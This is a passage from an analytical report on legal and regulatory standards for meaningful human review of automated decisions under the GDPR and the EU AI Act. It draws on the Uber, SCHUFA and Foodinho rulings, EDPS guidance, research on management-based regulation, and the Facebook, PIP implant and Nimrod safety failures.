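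*Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023) arose from a decision covered in the 2023 review. The Berlin authority had fined a property company €14.5 million under Article 25(1) and other provisions for keeping tenants' data in an archive after it no longer needed them. The Court held that authorities may fine a company only if it committed the breach intentionally or negligently. They do not have to identify a responsible individual or show that management knew of the breach. A company can be at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realised it was breaking the GDPR.

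In *juris* (C-741/21, 2024), a lawyer objected to advertising from a legal database company but kept receiving it. The company said it had a system for handling objections and that an employee had failed to follow instructions. The Court held that a controller cannot avoid paying compensation simply by blaming someone who acts under its authority. The controller must make sure its employees apply its instructions correctly.

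None of these rulings interprets Article 25 or concerns the AI Act, which has its own rules on penalties, but they suggest how European courts may treat a firm that relies on a built-in safeguard. A single wrongful rejection would probably not prove that an approval gate was inadequate, though the firm might have to produce the evidence that it was adequate. *juris* would also make it harder for an employer to defend itself by blaming a recruiter for clicking too quickly.

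### Limits of the record

Published decisions over-represent failures, because an authority that finds nothing wrong often has no reason to publish a decision. Many of the security cases also began with a reported breach, a complaint or a press story, so the authority examined the safeguard knowing that something had gone wrong. That knowledge makes almost any measure look weaker. An inspector who examines a product before an accident might judge it more favourably.

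The small number of accepted designs is therefore poor evidence that most designs are bad. The little evidence from outside enforcement is not reassuring. Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that the British authority audited 11 groups of schools, with their consent, and found that 72% had not documented or explained how they minimised and pseudonymised personal data. The sample is tiny, and missing documents do not prove that the schools lacked protections.

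Authorities also disagree about whether Article 25 applies before anyone suffers harm. In the Belgian case, the complainant had never logged in, so Microsoft had not processed his data through the ministry's site. The Autorité de protection des données considered that citizens should be able to challenge a practice they believe unlawful without first accepting it. It noted that Article 25 applies from the moment a controller determines the means of processing. The Irish and Italian authorities have also applied the article preventively.

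Austria's authority, by contrast, refused to act on a man's complaint that a public repository exposed his data, because he could not show that anyone had improperly accessed it. The Finnish authority gave a housing company only a warning for unlawfully requesting health data, because the company had not yet collected any. This disagreement should matter less for providers under the AI Act, because their products must meet the requirements before they reach the market.

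Even in a single case, regulators can disagree about whether a safeguard is acceptable. The recruitment agency Michael Page asked a Dutch woman for identity documents when she requested her data. Spain's authority at first considered this a legitimate way to prevent unauthorised access. The Portuguese and Berlin authorities objected that the agency had no reason to doubt who she was, and that collecting the documents created a risk of identity theft. Spain's authority then re-examined the case and fined the agency €300,000.

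The fines in the review are not always final, because courts can overturn the authorities' decisions. The Brussels appeals court annulled a €5,000 fine against a mayor who had used citizens' email addresses for an election campaign, because the authority had not properly justified the fine and had ignored that the breach was unintentional.

An authority can still find that a certified system breaches the GDPR, because Article 25(3) treats approved certification as "an element to demonstrate compliance". ISO 31700, the international standard on privacy by design for consumer products, has even less legal weight, and a company may follow all 30 of its requirements and still breach the GDPR. A presumption of conformity under the AI Act would give providers a stronger position, but only for the requirements that the harmonised standard covers.

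## How courts and regulators treated nominal human review

Few of the Article 25 cases depended on the role of a person assigned to check a machine's decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR raises that issue directly by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of online recruitment without any human intervention.

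Under the GDPR, a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with them, authorised by EU or national law, or based on their explicit consent. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These restrictions do not apply if a human made the decision, so courts and regulators have had to decide when a firm's claimed human review is real.

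The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that preceded the EDPB, said in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's result and has no actual influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. A genuine reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, controllers should also record in their impact assessments how far humans are involved and at what stage.

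An employer could use a job description and the software's permission settings to show that a recruiter has authority, and training records to show competence. The recruiter's actual influence is harder to show because it depends on what they do with real applications. The guidelines do not specify how many proposals a reviewer should reverse or how long a review should take, and they do not bind courts.

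### The Uber and Ola rulings

Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud challenged the company in the Amsterdam District Court. Uber told the court that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols. It said two employees had to agree before an account was deactivated. In March 2021 the court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention", the law firm De Clercq reports. The drivers had not contested Uber's account of the process, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court ordered the company to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

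The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about Uber's reviews on 4 April 2023. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, reports that the court rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop" and found the reviews to be "only a symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary gives the court's reasoning. Uber said its Risk team in Cracow had investigated each case by hand, but it did not show that this work was much more than symbolic. Nobody had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber had called its decisions final, with no possibility of reactivation.

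On paper, Uber's review process was the same in both rulings. It required two trained employees to agree, which is a stronger safeguard than the single approval step in most oversight products and resembles the two-person check that the AI Act prescribes for biometric matches. Uber lost because it could not show what the reviewers had contributed, but the ruling does not prove that the reviews were a sham. Records of drivers the team had investigated and cleared might have changed the result, though a log listing only two approvals per case would probably not have helped much.

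The court decided two related cases on the same day. According to WageIndicator, one concerned how Uber matched drivers with rides, set prices in advance and calculated average ratings, and in the other, Ola's drivers asked about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and the allocation of rides. The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the companies' algorithms.

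The drivers had asked for information, so the main consequence for Uber was having to disclose data. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) page.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed a much larger fine of €824.99 million on Uber for making automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and failing to inform drivers about them. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

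CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so this fine was not a ruling on token review. It covered temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The drivers in the appeal case had lost their accounts permanently over alleged fraud, the type of decision in which Uber said its team was involved.

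Together, the two cases suggest that a later human review does not excuse an earlier automatic step that itself has serious effects. When the software blocks a driver, the driver loses income at once, even if an investigator later restores the account. A CV-screening tool could create the same problem if it automatically removed applicants from a shortlist and a recruiter looked at them only after interviews had begun.

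Uber may also have to defend how it distributes work. In a collective claim described on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, a foundation alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 because its software decides without human intervention which drivers are offered rides.

### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *SCHUFA Holding* case (C-634/21, 2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced information and that the lender made the decision.

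The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It was also concerned about a gap in protection, because if only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

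The SCHUFA judgment weakens the defence that software only recommends. If recruiters must confirm every rejection but reject nearly everyone below a certain score, an authority could treat the scoring as the decision. The Court did not say how often people must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it. Its reasoning does not automatically apply to software suppliers, because SCHUFA held the data and produced the scores as a controller, while the supplier of a CV-screening tool often acts as the employer's processor.

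Authorities and courts have continued to apply Article 22 to scoring. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists a September 2025 Austrian decision that found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an authority's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

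### Foodinho and the missing route to a human

Italy's Garante has twice fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group. Foodinho's software gave each rider an "excellence score", based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and let riders with higher scores book shifts earlier. In 2021 the Garante fined the company €2.6 million. Among other breaches, it found that Foodinho had not guaranteed riders a way to obtain human intervention or contest the software's decisions, including decisions to exclude them from work.

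The Garante investigated Foodinho again after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022 and the company sent an automatic message deactivating his account. In November 2024, the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It again found that the company lacked proper measures to ensure human intervention in both the excellence score and the assignment of orders.

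Foodinho had not given riders an adequate way to reach a human reviewer, so the Garante did not have to assess the quality of a reviewer's work. Software can help with this kind of failure by sending a rider's objection to a named employee and keeping the account open until that employee replies, a procedure Foodinho lacked. The next dispute would then be over whether the employee had considered the objection properly, as it was for Uber.

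### What regulators now want to see

The Court of Appeal found no proof that Uber's reviewers had made a difference, the Court of Justice relied on how regularly banks followed the score, and the Garante found no adequate procedure. Neither how long reviewers spent on each decision nor how often they overrode the system settled any of these cases. Recent guidance calls for more systematic evidence.

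In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, examines why human review fails. The paper adopts four conditions for effective review from earlier research. Reviewers need a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role, such as a commitment to fair outcomes.

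In several of its examples, people had the power to override an automated result but could not use it freely. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared questions from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, while management set targets for the number of notices. A software inspection of the Polish system would have found the override, but only interviews or internal instructions would have revealed that some managers had forbidden its use.

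The paper proposes "a presumption of automation by default" where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations. A deployer would arrange oversight as if the system acted alone. This goes further than the 2018 guidelines, since an employer could not claim human review merely because a person made the final click. But the paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so an authority that adopted the presumption would have to find its own legal basis for it.

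The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns much of this into measurable checks. It suggests that institutions record how often reviewers override the system, how many errors they detect and how quickly they react, and that institutions set a maximum workload for each shift. Staff should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Auditors should examine a fixed share of the decision logs, for instance 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable decisions. The checklist also states that a system is not ready for use if it needs frequent human correction to avoid harm.

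The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal compliance test. It may still indicate how the EDPS will approach enforcement, because the EDPS is also the market surveillance authority for AI systems that EU institutions use, according to its *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026).

Override rates are hard to interpret as evidence, though software can easily collect them. The EDPS paper cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) makes the general point that a near absence of overrides may mean either that the system is excellent or that people rely on it too much.

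A recruiter's rate of agreement with the CV-screening tool means little unless somebody has independently checked a sample of the decisions and knows how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the tool proposes 1,000 rejections, of which 40 are wrong. A recruiter who catches every error overrides 40 proposals and agrees with 96%. A recruiter who reverses 40 at random has the same agreement rate but corrects fewer than two errors on average.

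The Dutch authority has concentrated on reviewers' powers. In March 2025 it opened a consultation on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. According to PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when there is good reason.

The UK has taken a more permissive approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by automated means alone if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

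The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful. Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, look at all the input data and take other relevant factors into account. A recruiter who sees only a score and an approval button could hardly do this.

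### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The EU may also relax its rule on automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a Digital Omnibus, separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. PPC Land reports that the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would make clear that a firm may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

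The EU has not adopted this change, so the existing Article 22 still applies. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed only on their negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announcement. They had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

If the rewrite passes, firms will have less reason to claim that a human made a decision, and authorities may have fewer such claims to examine. The AI Act's human oversight duty would not change, because it does not depend on whether Article 22 applies.

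### Taking part in a decision and overseeing a system

These rulings are only a partial guide to the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person genuinely took part in a particular decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use. *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, offers a way to distinguish the two.

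The paper calls an approver's role constitutive and an overseer's role corrective, and compares the approver to a gate and the overseer to a switch. If the recruiter goes home early, a tool that needs approval for each rejection sends none, while a tool that sends each rejection after an hour unless the recruiter objects sends them all.

The distinction also exposes a flaw in gates that deny by default, such as the purchasing rule in *SARC*, which require a human to approve a request but not to refuse it. If a CV-screening tool worked this way, its default rejections would look solely automated under Article 22, even though the tool has a human approval step.

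A supervisor can watch the system live and stop a decision before it takes effect, which is the only form of supervision that can protect the applicant whose case is being decided. A supervisor can also review logs later and change how the system behaves in future, or set limits in advance and revise them with experience.

A CV-screening tool can pass the test in Article 22 of the GDPR and fail the one in Article 14 of the AI Act. Suppose a competent recruiter reads every CV, talks to colleagues and makes each decision personally, with the tool's score as one factor. Article 22 would probably not restrict those decisions. But if the tool shows only the score, doesn't explain its limits and gives the recruiter no way to discover that it marks down foreign degrees, nobody can oversee it effectively. The provider could then be in breach of Article 14, even though a human decided every case.

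If the tool sends rejections by itself, while a trained supervisor monitors error patterns and can reverse any result or halt the tool, the design might satisfy Article 14. But the supervisor never looks at most applicants, so their rejections are based solely on automated processing. The employer would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and consent or contractual necessity would be hard to establish for a job applicant.

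*Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that human oversight always means a corrective role, which the overseer must be prepared and able to perform. This oversimplifies the Act. Under Article 14(5), the deployer cannot act on a biometric match until two people have checked it, and legislators put this requirement in the article on human oversight. The paper also reads Article 22 literally, as a test of whether a human was present. The 2018 guidelines and the Amsterdam appeal ruling already require more than presence, so the two tests are closer in practice than the paper's taxonomy suggests.

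The paper accepts that one person may hold both roles but warns that they conflict. A recruiter who has approved hundreds of the tool's proposals is badly placed to notice that the tool is unreliable. The paper recommends that an independent person review overall patterns, or that the software show reviewers where their judgments differ from an independent benchmark. A provider can build the comparison, but the employer has to appoint the independent reviewer.

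The Article 22 record is most useful for deployers. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have the authority and competence that the 2018 guidelines call for. An authority that has asked Uber what its reviewers did could easily ask an employer the same question. The record is less useful for providers because the courts were judging how firms had treated particular people, whereas Article 14 applies to a product before anyone has used it.

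The burden of proof may differ too. The drivers won their appeal on this point because Uber could not substantiate its account, and the GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply. The AI Act requires providers to demonstrate on request that their systems meet its requirements, but Article 26 has no equally explicit rule for deployers. An employer with poor records might therefore find it easier to defend its recruiters' work under the AI Act than Uber did under the GDPR, at least until a court decides how much a deployer must prove.

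## What happened under other management-based rules

The privacy decisions show how authorities judge one firm's safeguards, but not whether an industry does less harm once the law makes every firm plan its own. Researchers have tested this for pollution by comparing firms with and without such a duty, and official figures give rougher evidence for food. Three well-documented failures, involving a social network, a breast implant and a military aircraft, show how a firm can have the required structure and still miss the danger.

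### When regulators should ask for a plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene:

- A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps. It might require every CV-screening tool to have the same approval screen.
- A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the means to the firm. It might require recruiters to catch nine in ten wrongful rejections.
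- A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage. It might require the provider to find out how recruiters miss errors and to plan against it.

Most of Article 14 is closest to the third type, though its two-person biometric check is closer to the first.

The choice of rule depends on what the regulator can find out at reasonable cost. If it can measure results accurately and cheaply, a performance-based rule can work. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, it can identify and require a good method. When neither holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for a management-based rule, because firms know their own operations better than inspectors do. Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020), in *Regulating Agencies*, add that such rules are also useful when nobody understands the risk well.

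A firm may know a great deal about its risks and still gain nothing by acting on them, so Coglianese and Lazer model its choice in two steps. Planning costs the firm Cp, and carrying out the plan brings a net payoff M, which may be negative. The firm expects a penalty P1 if it does not plan, and P2 if it plans but does not act. Once it has a plan, it will act only if M is greater than −P2, meaning that any net loss from acting is smaller than the expected penalty.

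Suppose an employer's plan shows that it needs another recruiter to check the tool's rejections, at a net cost of €50,000 a year. If an authority has a 5% chance each year of catching an employer that does nothing, the fine would have to exceed €1 million for hiring to be cheaper.

Enforcing only the second step can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The expected value of planning is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change that benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to make it at a cost of $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to plan. An employer could have the same reason not to test whether its recruiters notice the tool's errors.

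Coglianese and Lazer think that firms most commonly lose money both by planning and by acting, so the regulator has to enforce both. Human oversight probably fits this case, because most of the harm from a wrongful rejection falls on the applicant.

### Does human oversight fit the conditions?

AI oversight clearly meets the condition that the regulated firms vary. High-risk systems range from credit scoring to medical devices, their users range from small employers to hospitals, and the technology changes quickly. A single prescribed interface would suit few of these systems and users.

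The condition about measurement is only partly met. A single approved rejection provides little evidence of a recruiter's judgment. Planted errors or an independent review of a sample would provide more, though both require extra resources. This weakens the case for relying on plans alone.

Regulators can combine management-based rules with performance standards. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) requires meat plants to plan for contamination and also sets limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Similarly, an authority could let providers choose their oversight measures but ask for the results of an error-detection test, although Article 14 does not set a pass mark for such a test.

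Lawmakers also must decide how detailed to make the planning duty. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires little more than a reasonable, good-faith effort to find ways to use less of them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires chemical plants to write instructions for eight situations, including start-up, emergency shutdown and equipment inspection. Inspectors struggle to enforce vague duties consistently, while very detailed ones remove the flexibility that justified the approach. Article 14, with its list of abilities, has a level of detail between these two extremes.

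A management-based rule also needs a regulator that can recognise a good plan. Carrigan and colleagues point out that this is hardest under the conditions that favour such rules, because inspectors cannot easily compare the plans of very different firms. A market surveillance authority would need staff who understand interfaces, workloads and human error as well as software.

### Pollution plans in 14 American states

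Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989, after a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases that many residents blamed on contamination. Industry agreed to the law to avoid outright bans on chemicals, according to Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies* (2006). Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace them through the plant and plan how to use less. A state-authorised planner certifies each plan, but the firm does not have to carry it out. Even so, in a survey cited by Coglianese and Lazer, about 80% of facilities said they had implemented at least some of the projects they had identified.

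The best evidence that such laws work comes from *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007). Fourteen states adopted the laws and the others did not, so Bennear could follow just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compare changes at plants subject to the laws with changes at other plants. This design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, because a national trend, such as a recession or a new federal rule, would affect both groups.

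Plants subject to planning laws reduced their toxic releases more than comparable plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, put the effect at a 30% reduction in emissions. An earlier presentation of the research put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes).

The difference had disappeared six years after the laws took effect. Firms may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out of them, or plants in other states may have caught up. If planning only led firms to make improvements sooner, it still prevented some pollution, but a regulator could not assume that a plan approved once would keep producing benefits.

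The comparison depends on what plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register of releases, and plants might have changed their reporting as well as their pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state pollution-prevention programmes, found that programmes which made prevention cheaper significantly reduced releases. Programmes that increased monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. A company that starts measuring properly may look worse than one that does not, and so could an employer that starts counting its recruiters' mistakes.

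Massachusetts credited its law with at least part of a 41% fall in toxic chemical use and an 87% fall in emissions between 1990 and 1999. But Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states without comparable programmes also did better than the national average, so the law's apparent effect depends on which states Massachusetts is compared with.

### Food plants and their inspectors

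In the late 1990s, US regulators began to require food processors to follow a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A processor lists the hazards at each stage of production and finds the points where it can control them, such as a cooking step. It sets a limit for each point, checks that the process stays within the limit, corrects any failure and keeps records. Inspectors had previously relied largely on sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria.

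The share of USDA meat and poultry samples contaminated with *Salmonella* fell by about 10% to 60% after the change, depending on the product. Over a similar period, from 1996 to 2001, the combined incidence of illness from seven types of foodborne bacteria fell by 23%.

These figures are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of planning. There was no comparison group, and the USDA had introduced its bacterial limits as part of the same reform. Plants may have become cleaner because they had to plan, because the government tested their meat, or for both reasons. Coglianese and Lazer call the data a limited before-and-after estimate.

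Compliance with the planning duty was poor. The USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, slightly less than 1% of those it inspected, and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them the hazard analysis was incomplete. Inspectors were present at meat plants continuously, but according to a 2002 report by Congress's audit office, they could evaluate whether a plant followed its plan but lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said reviewing every plan could take up to five more years.

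The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only about once a year. The inspector usually examined a single product line, and about half the time that line was not running, so the visit became a check of paperwork. Three years after the duty began, most fish processors still had noncompliant plans.

Firms also had little reason to write down a hazard that inspectors were unlikely to find, especially if it was expensive to fix. The regulator relies on the firm because the firm knows more about its own hazards, but this also lets the firm conceal them. A provider of CV-screening software could likewise document the risk that a recruiter clicks the wrong button and leave out the risk that recruiters stop reading CVs.

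Officials enforcing the AI Act are likely to have the same difficulty as the meat inspectors. They can confirm that a recruiter approved every rejection as the provider's instructions required, but they need different skills to judge whether those instructions would lead a recruiter to notice a bad rejection.

### An uneven record

In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash reviewed Bennear's early results and three other studies presented at a Harvard conference. They found effects ranging from clearly positive to nonexistent, and concluded that management-based strategies deserve serious consideration but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the main form of environmental protection.

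In one of the other studies, researchers surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities. Suppliers that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer demanded it reported more progress than other firms on energy use, recycling and spills, but no better compliance with the law. Another study examined a voluntary EPA programme for metal finishers. The more than 300 firms that joined showed improvements since 1992, but many of these came before the programme started in 1998. The last study covered a successful campaign to clean up Boston's Charles River, and the researchers attributed much of its success to the enforcement action that accompanied it.

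The participants thought a management-based strategy needs a clear goal, a reliable measure of progress and enough incentive. Several also believed it works only, or at least best, when firms expect tougher regulation if they fail.

Their 2006 chapter reviews wider research on environmental management systems and reaches a somewhat more optimistic conclusion. Most of the studies it cites link these systems to better environmental results. But British sites with such systems kept better records and trained more workers than similar sites without them, yet had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions, so someone who inspected only the records and training would have thought those sites safer.

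Firms that adopt a management system may also differ from other firms in ways that explain their results. The timber company Louisiana-Pacific introduced its system after the EPA took it to court, so the lawsuit may have caused both the system and the improvements. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares a management system to a novelist's word processor, which does not explain why the novel is good.

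Newer reviews refine this picture but do not overturn it. Coglianese and Starobin (2020), in *Management-Based Regulation*, still present the approach as suited to problems that other rules handle poorly, and they describe both its advantages and its disadvantages. Carrigan and colleagues warn that firms can treat planning as one more routine step, and that regulators may need to inspect whether firms use their plans. Neither review gives a reason to think that a required structure works regardless of who checks it.

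### Facebook's privacy programme

In 2012 the FTC finalised an order against Facebook, now Meta, to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to set up a comprehensive privacy programme, put named employees in charge of it, identify foreseeable risks, and introduce and test reasonable controls. An independent professional had to assess the programme every two years for 20 years and certify that its controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy.

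The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments. Facebook's management described the programme and listed its controls, and PwC tested whether those controls operated. The lawyer Megan Gray criticised this type of assessment in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), because an assessor who starts from a company's own assertions may never ask whether the company chose the right controls.

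PwC concluded in its report for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's controls were operating effectively. During those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people had installed the developer's personality quiz, but Facebook's settings at the time also let the app collect data about their friends. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people.

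In its 2019 complaint, the US government alleged that Facebook had not screened developers before giving them access to large amounts of data. It also alleged that Facebook had enforced its rules unevenly, partly according to how much money each developer brought in. If so, the programme contained controls but relied on the goodwill of outside companies to contain a major risk. An assessor could miss this even after confirming that many of the listed controls worked.

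Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accepted a much stricter order. It had to review the privacy risks of new products before launch, set up an independent privacy committee on its board and have its chief executive certify compliance. Under the new order, assessors had to gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves, and could no longer rely primarily on what management told them.

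Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the financial incentives behind the violations. Coglianese and Lazer's model also gives reason to ask about those incentives, since even a large penalty deters only if it outweighs the expected gain.

The change to the assessor's role seems to have made a difference. In 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions on Meta, citing gaps and weaknesses that the new independent assessor had found in the privacy programme. Meta disputed the FTC's case. Better access is a plausible explanation for the more critical findings, but not a proven one, because Meta's programme may also have changed between the assessments.

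An auditor of an oversight product could make the same mistake by testing each control on the provider's list without asking whether the provider chose the right ones.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants across Europe with the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. For breast implants, the manufacturer also needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. PIP chose and paid a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, which examined PIP's design documents and quality system.

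PIP claimed to use an approved medical-grade silicone gel but filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. The French medicines regulator discovered this in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court later convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

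TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer, PIP, eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests on the implants. Mas admitted that staff hid the evidence before inspections. Delivery notes and invoices might have revealed what the company was buying, because staff could hide barrels for a day more easily than they could make the company's purchases match a false recipe.

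Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for compensation. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the medical devices directive then in force placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine products or inspect business records. But a notified body with evidence of a possible defect had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies act to protect the people who use the devices, but left the conditions for their liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

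The EU had already begun to tighten the system. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits and test samples. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 closed some of the gaps the Court had found in the old law by making unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years.

PIP committed fraud, so its case is weak evidence about honest firms that overestimate their safeguards. But it shows that a certificate may establish little about the product a customer receives. TÜV Rheinland had approved a documented system for making implants, and PIP made implants that didn't match the documentation. An oversight product could differ from its approved version without fraud, for instance if an employer switches off the panel that explains each score because it slows recruiters down.

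### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The organisation responsible for the system must identify the hazards, explain how it controls them and justify its conclusion. Britain made safety cases central to offshore regulation after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. Carrigan and Harrington write that operators must explain, among other things, how they will prevent blowouts and protect workers in an emergency. The British regulator must approve an operator's plan, whereas Norwegian operators develop theirs with the regulator and labour organisations and need no final approval.

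A careful provider might prepare something like a safety case for human oversight. The provider would have to argue that recruiters can detect and correct the tool's errors, and support each step with evidence. But safety cases can also become mere paperwork. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and touched a very hot air duct. BAE Systems, the aircraft's design authority, had prepared a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005 with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

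*The Nimrod Review* (2009), written for the government by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the accident's wider causes. Haddon-Cave called the safety case “a lamentable job from start to finish” and found that it had missed the key dangers. The design that put fuel near the hot duct was decades old, and a careful analysis should have identified it as a serious fire risk.

BAE Systems presented its work as complete in 2004, although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Ministry staff did not check the work properly, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read the reports carefully enough. Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a general belief that the Nimrod was “safe anyway” because it had flown for some 30 years. People who believe this write a safety case to document a conclusion they have already reached.

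In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which landed safely. Haddon-Cave regarded the incident as a missed warning about the risks from ageing hot-air ducts.

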